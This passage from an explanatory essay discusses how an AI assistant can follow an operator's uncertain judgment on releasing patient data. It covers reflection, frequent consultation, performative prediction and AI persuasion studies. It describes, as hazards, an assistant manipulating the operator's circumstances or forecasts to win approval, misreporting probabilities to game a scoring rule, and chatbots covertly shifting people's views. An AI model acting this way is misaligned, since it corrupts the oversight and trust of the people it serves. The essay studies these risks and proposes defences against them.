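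One remedy is to search less hard. Demski mentions quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of taking the best. In the example, about 1% of the top tenth are traps, however many plans the assistant considers. The operator's average rating is then about 62, which is close to the best result in the last column and far better than 27, but below the 73 that the best of 1,000 plans would have earned without traps. The assistant doesn't need to know what the traps look like, but a 1% chance of picking one may still be too high when the harm is permanent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explores another remedy, a pessimistic correction to the scores that doesn't require retraining the reward model.

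### If reflection could end either way

Suppose the assistant has avoided all of these problems, and there really is a 70% chance that the operator would approve the release after a week's thought. If she had already spent the week and reached a verdict the assistant hadn't seen, the 70% would describe the assistant's ignorance of that verdict. If she is going to spend the week, the assistant can wait for her verdict. But if the assistant acts on a prediction about a week of thought that will never happen, and small accidents would have decided her verdict, it is hard to see what fact would make "she endorses the release" true.

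Demski raises the same doubt about people's values in general, and asks why anyone should think a single "true" utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, captures them. If there isn't one, it is unclear how to even ask how well an AI is doing.

One answer is that there is no fact about which verdict the operator would reach, so either is acceptable. This seems reasonable when little is at stake, as when she could come to prefer either of two fonts for a report. For the data set, it gives too much power to whoever controls the accidents that affect her verdict. An assistant that wanted to release the data could schedule her lunch with the lawyer early in the week, predict a yes, and point out that she would sincerely endorse the result. The patients would also bear the consequences of the release, whether or not there was a fact about her verdict.

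The verdicts may not deserve equal weight, either. When a person's preference changes, Keswani and colleagues think the reason for the change should determine whether an AI follows the earlier preference, the later one, both, or neither. The AI should follow the later preference if she has learned something or worked out what matters to her, but ignore the change if she was tired or distracted. A record of her choices often isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so they recommend asking people for their reasons as well. For people whose views have not yet formed, they suggest presenting more cases and waiting. If someone prefers to think through every case afresh, the AI could follow her current view and show her where her answers conflict.

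The assistant can filter out some noise by counting a verdict only if the operator gives it twice, on separate days. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently each time, two matching answers reflect her usual view about 97% of the time. However, 24% of requests get no verdict, which amounts to choosing "neither" for those. The filter also doesn't help when she could settle on either of two views, because she would then repeat that view every day.

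A more cautious answer is to act only where the possible outcomes of the operator's reflection agree, much as Yudkowsky proposed when spread is wide. For example, if every version of the operator would let one trusted laboratory use the data on the hospital's computers, the assistant could arrange this without knowing what she would ultimately conclude.

Maximizing expected approval doesn't guarantee such a compromise. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she would come to care most about research and a 30% chance that she would care most about privacy. The first version rates full publication at 10 and the second rates it at 0, while both rate restricted access at 6. Publication has the higher expected rating, 7 against 6, so the assistant publishes despite the second version's rating of 0. Demski worries about cases like this, in which an AI sacrifices one plausible set of values for a gain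 on the others. Stuart Armstrong, whose ideas Demski was criticizing, replied that the loss is likely to be limited if the values include steep penalties for losing anything important. If the second version instead rates publication at −10, publication's expected rating falls to 4 and the assistant chooses restricted access. The compromise therefore depends on the assistant knowing how strongly each version would object.

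Requiring agreement limits what the assistant can do, because the more ways her reflection could end, the fewer actions all of them will support. Waiting may be objectionable too, because a version of her who cares most about research might blame the assistant for every month that a treatment is delayed. If the outcomes also disagree about waiting, no option satisfies the rule.

The remaining answer is to let the operator choose the procedure now, such as spending a week with the file and then talking to the lawyer. The result is then correct by definition, because there is no further fact it could get wrong. Armstrong similarly proposed defining the values an AI should follow by a process for constructing them.

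The operator might choose a different procedure on another day, but she has the authority to choose, and the assistant doesn't have to predict a choice she has actually made. Her choice seems a better basis for acting than a verdict from a hypothetical week that the assistant selected. Agreement between outcomes is a sensible default for requests that her procedure doesn't cover.

The procedure could still end in a yes or a no, even with the same week and the same lawyer. The operator can decide in advance what the assistant should do when it thinks both verdicts are likely. She might tell it to give the laboratory restricted access and to publish nothing until she has actually spent the week.

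## Can frequent consultation replace long-range prediction?

An assistant that talks to its operator every day can forecast what she will think a few days ahead, ask her, and start again, rather than forecast what she will think next year. If that works, the limits on long-range prediction matter much less than they seem to. Some people think they hardly matter for alignment in the first place.

### Does a goal need a forecast?

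According to one argument, unpredictability makes it practically impossible to build an AI that never games its goals by satisfying their letter while missing their point. When a forecast of a complex system such as an economy fails, the forecaster can't tell from the failure alone whether they left out a variable that matters or started from imprecise measurements. Designers therefore can't be sure which variables belong in the AI's goal, and they will leave some out. A system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) pursues only what the reward measures, so it will eventually exploit the omission.

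Critics offer the thermostat as a counterexample. Its owner can set it to 20 degrees without knowing any of next winter's temperatures, because it keeps measuring the room and correcting the heating. Defenders of the argument reply that it was about advanced, general-purpose systems. The critics respond that even designers who could forecast every physical system perfectly would have no reliable way to write down everything they care about and get an AI to adopt it, so the danger of gaming would remain. The defenders accept this, but still think that gaming can't be prevented without solving unpredictability too.

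The thermostat is evidence against even that weaker claim, at least for goals that someone can measure along the way. Judging an outcome is also easier than forecasting it. A couple can want a dry wedding without knowing whether it will rain, and a planner who picks a Saturday that turns out to be wet hasn't gamed their preference.

Another reply defines an aligned AI as one that does what its overseer would want if she were in its position and knew what it knew. Such an AI doesn't need to forecast far ahead, because it will have newer information when it has to act. The defenders object that this information may still be inadequate. An AI trading in a chaotic market might follow a strategy that looks harmless for a month and does damage later, and they doubt that every long-term goal can be split into steps short enough to forecast. The worry is fair for actions whose results arrive late,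 but a human trader could forecast the same market only about as far ahead, so a bad result wouldn't show that the AI was misaligned.

### Keeping the ball near the flippers

People have had a similar argument about pinball. Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) used the twelve-bounce limit to argue that chaos restricts the skill of any intelligence, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Heninger also described how professional players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

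Critics think this description undermines the conclusion. Good players score highly without predicting twelve bounces, and the argument would be the same if the limit were 13 bounces or 1,200. The calculation shows a limit on how far ahead a player can predict, which doesn't limit the score. If the error grows fivefold at each bounce, a player who sees the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter and can redirect it every three bounces never faces an error of more than about 12.5 mm, less than the radius of a disk.

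Engineers also use quick corrections to make up for poor forecasts. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is unstable and would escape within milliseconds, but automatic controllers adjust the magnets fast enough to hold it. This works only while the controller stays in contact with the system, because an unstable system soon departs from its intended state once the corrections end.

The pinball dispute is part of a larger one about whether chaos would stop a superintelligence from outwitting people. The argument that it would is roughly that plans depend on predictions and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so no AI could plan much better than we do. Critics point out that the same reasoning would imply that humans can't plan. The argument also requires that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world and that no AI could avoid or alter the chaotic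 parts, and nobody has shown either. An overseer therefore can't count on being unpredictable to protect her, since an AI that can't predict her might be able to change her circumstances until it can.

### How often should the assistant ask?

Weather forecasters at ECMWF start a new forecast twice a day from new observations, which removes much of the error built up since the last one. If errors double every three days, a single forecast for a whole year would need a 10³⁶-fold gain in starting precision, whereas about 120 fresh measurements can cover the same year.

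Asking the operator again corrects the assistant's forecast in the same way. How often it needs to ask depends on how fast her views drift. Suppose she has a policy on sharing data with partner laboratories, and there is a chance *s* each week that she switches to the opposite policy. If the assistant last asked her *t* weeks ago, the chance that her answer still holds is

½ + ½(1 − 2*s*)^*t*.

Under the cost-loss rule, the assistant can rely on a yes as long as this chance is at least *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the loss from a regretted release. The table shows how long the chance stays at or above that threshold.

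| Chance of a switch each week | *L* = 2 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks | 6 days | 1 day |
| 1% | 1 year | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 2 years | 5 months |

These figures hold only if every answer reflects her real policy. If she gives her usual answer only 86% of the time, one yes isn't enough when *L* is 10, even a minute after she gives it. Two matching answers on separate days are enough, and if there is a 1% chance each week that her policy switches, the assistant can rely on them for about seven weeks.

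Interruptions have a cost too. Let *c* be the cost of one question and *D* the harm done by following an outdated policy for a week. If the assistant asks every *T* weeks and *s* is small, the average weekly cost is about

*c*/*T* + *DsT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*Ds*)). If her views drift four times as fast, the assistant should ask twice as often. It can estimate *s* from how often her answers have changed before, but a fixed schedule will miss sudden changes. If a patient sues the hospital on Monday, the assistant should ask on Monday.

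### Where asking again fails

Frequent consultation can't replace long-range prediction when an action is irreversible. If an assistant publishes a data set of patients' histories on Tuesday and learns on Thursday that the operator regrets it, the histories are already public. Before publishing, the assistant has to predict her views for as long as the consequences will last, or wait until she has finished thinking. Consultation works much better if the assistant gives restricted access to the data instead, because she can end that access at any time.

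Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can respond. If an intruder is copying 100 patient records a second and the operator takes ten minutes to answer a message, the intruder will have 60,000 records by then. The operator has to decide in advance what the assistant should do, as engineers do when they program a fusion reactor's controllers, and then review the rule when there is more time.

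The number of questions is also a problem. An assistant that asks 300 questions an hour, at ten seconds each, takes up 50 minutes of its operator's every hour, and the operator will probably stop reading them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence of this from an AI coding agent, whose users approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. That might only mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which it secretly replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of them stopped it. About 17% did so when the request came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

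The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect if people stop reading. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual commands. The plans may have been worse than the commands, but it also seems likely that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

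### When the question changes the answer

Asking the operator about the data set can change the judgment the assistant is trying to learn. The question makes her think about the data set, perhaps for the first time, and its wording may influence her answer. If the assistant adds that it expects her to approve, she will also consider that forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

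*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Some social scientists had thought this impossible, because people would also react to any correction the forecaster made for their reaction, and so on forever. Let *R*(*f*) be what happens when someone announces the forecast *f*. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that, by their theorem, at least one forecast satisfies *R*(*f*) = *f* if *R* is continuous and bounded. For a probability, *R*(0) can't be below 0 and *R*(1) can't be above 1, so a continuous curve from one to the other has to meet the line *R*(*f*) = *f* somewhere.

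For example, suppose that when the assistant announces a probability *f* of approval, the operator's actual chance of approving is

*R*(*f*) = 0.2 + 0.6*f*.

If the assistant announces a 90% chance, the actual chance is 74%, and if it announces 10%, the actual chance is 26%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate. An assistant that starts at 90% and keeps correcting its forecast would next announce 74%, then 64%, then 59%, gradually approaching 50%.

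However, a forecaster who knows *R* doesn't have to find the correct forecast by trial and error, because it can solve *R*(*f*) = *f* before announcing anything. If the operator dislikes being second-guessed, so that *R*(*f*) = 1 − *f*, the corrections jump between 90% and 10% forever, but a forecast of 50% is still correct. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a philosopher who had thought their theorem depended on the corrections converging.

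*R* is hard to know, partly because the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. There may also be no correct forecast. For example, if the operator approves 90% of the time when the forecast is below 50%, and 10% of the time otherwise, *R* jumps at 50% and every forecast is wrong. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may fail to exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

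An operator who defers completely to the assistant causes the opposite problem. If *R*(*f*) = *f*, any forecast *f* becomes correct once it is announced. The assistant could announce 90% for every request and be perfectly calibrated, but its record would be evidence only that the operator believes the assistant's forecasts.

A few very different forecasts can also each be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, but the bank would much prefer 10%.

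### Why a predictable overseer improves the score

When forecasts don't affect the outcome, the assistant gets its best expected Brier score (lower is better) by announcing the probability it actually believes. The table shows how the expected score changes when the operator responds to the announced forecast.

| Forecast announced | Chance of approval if *R*(*f*) = 0.2 + 0.6*f* | Expected Brier score | Expected Brier score if *R*(*f*) = *f* |
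|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |

With the first kind of operator, the only correct forecast gets the worst score. An assistant scores better by announcing that she is certain to approve. This forecast is false, but it raises her chance of approving to 80%, which makes her easier to predict. With the deferential operator, the assistant can get a perfect score by announcing that she is certain to approve or certain not to, and the score does not favor the verdict that is better for the patients.

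Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that normally makes honesty the best policy, not just the Brier score, can fail in this way. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from making it. Perdomo and colleagues give a milder case, a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the correct forecast is 75% heads, but the best-scoring forecast is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

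The assistant could instead forecast the result of each available action and leave the choice to the operator. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why this doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose one way of sharing the data has a 50% chance of leading to a useful discovery and another has a 25% chance. The operator will pick whichever looks better, and the assistant's score depends only on its forecast for the one she picks. An outcome with a 25% chance is easier to forecast well than one with a 50% chance. The assistant therefore scores better on average if it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance and accurately forecasts 25% for the second. She then picks the second, so the false forecast is never tested.

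Similar incentives arise when developers reward an AI for satisfying people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob hates the first exposure, so the system loses 100 points. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings over more than two steps will always convert him. Consulting Bob repeatedly after his conversion wouldn't reveal anything wrong, because he would approve each time.

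Using Bob's original preferences forever isn't a good answer either, because if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the AI often had to do nothing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that recommender systems, which choose what users see online, could have an incentive to make those users more predictable, but that an incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior. How developers train the system matters. If an assistant learns only from old verdicts, its predictions can't change them, so training doesn't directly reward influence. Hudson points out that influence could still arise if the assistant compares possible forecasts by the score it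 expects from each, or if a company keeps whichever version has the best record with real operators.

### How much can an AI change someone's mind?

This matters because what AI systems tell people can influence their judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 9, it moved lenient ratings from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and strict ones from 7.5 to about 7.0. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Ratings of cases that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

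The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the study was small. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants rated both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since none of those ratings directly measured whether participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

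A much larger set of experiments shows that the influence can move people toward the truth or away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Depending on their instructions, the models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants trusted AI more after conversations that promoted it.

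In both studies, people had a dedicated conversation about the question the AI was meant to influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

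That is less reassuring for an overseer. An assistant that consults her about the data set is discussing the exact question at hand, and she can't avoid the conversation without giving up her oversight. She may also have no settled view on it, whereas people often do in politics. However, all three studies used chatbots instructed to persuade. They show how an assistant could influence its operator's verdicts, but not that one trained to predict her would learn to do so.

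### Keeping the forecast out of the verdict

The simplest precaution is for the assistant to record its forecast where the operator can't see it, and then ask her. A forecast she never sees can't affect her answer, so honest forecasts again score best. If she wants to see forecasts because they save her time, the assistant could withhold a random tenth of them, and its developers could score only those. Comparing her answers with and without a visible forecast would also measure the forecasts' influence. If she approves 50% of requests when she hasn't seen a forecast, and 65% of similar requests after seeing a forecast of 75%, the forecast is raising her approval rate by 15 points. Being sure of a difference that size would take a few hundred requests.

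Even when the forecast is hidden, the assistant can still influence her through how it words the question. Competition might help. Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. If one of them steers the operator toward an easier question, its rivals benefit just as much, so it gains nothing. Hudson proved that when the predictors know the true probabilities, the operator can identify the action she most prefers. In toy-environment experiments, this training also removed manipulation a model had already learned. Competition would be less useful between two copies of one model, since neither would expose a mistake that both make.

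Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one, but the stakes vary so much between forecasts that the rules seem impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general.

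Some developers prefer to change how the system learns. They can treat the verdicts from one round as fixed, train the assistant to predict them, deploy it, and repeat. The assistant then gets no credit for changing the verdicts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, this kind of retraining settles on predictions that stay accurate after people react, provided that small changes in the model have small enough effects on people. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the result to models with a strong influence. If part of what the model predicts stays the same whatever the model does, suitably designed retraining finds the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence. For an operator with a lasting concern for privacy, retraining might therefore recover which way she leans, though not necessarily how strongly. It can't do this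 if she has no view apart from what the assistant tells her.

Limits on what the assistant may say also help. When Costello and colleagues told their models to give only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections could also reverse the damage. But an assistant can still mislead its operator by choosing which true facts to present, so she might have it give the best case for each answer before asking for her judgment.

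The assistant shouldn't try to avoid influencing the operator altogether. If it points out that some patients have recognizable histories, she may change her verdict, with good reason. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical model can describe manipulation in one scenario and welcome influence in another, so a formula alone can't distinguish them. The operator can say in advance which kinds of influence she welcomes, and ask the privacy lawyer to check a sample of the assistant's questions for any other kind.
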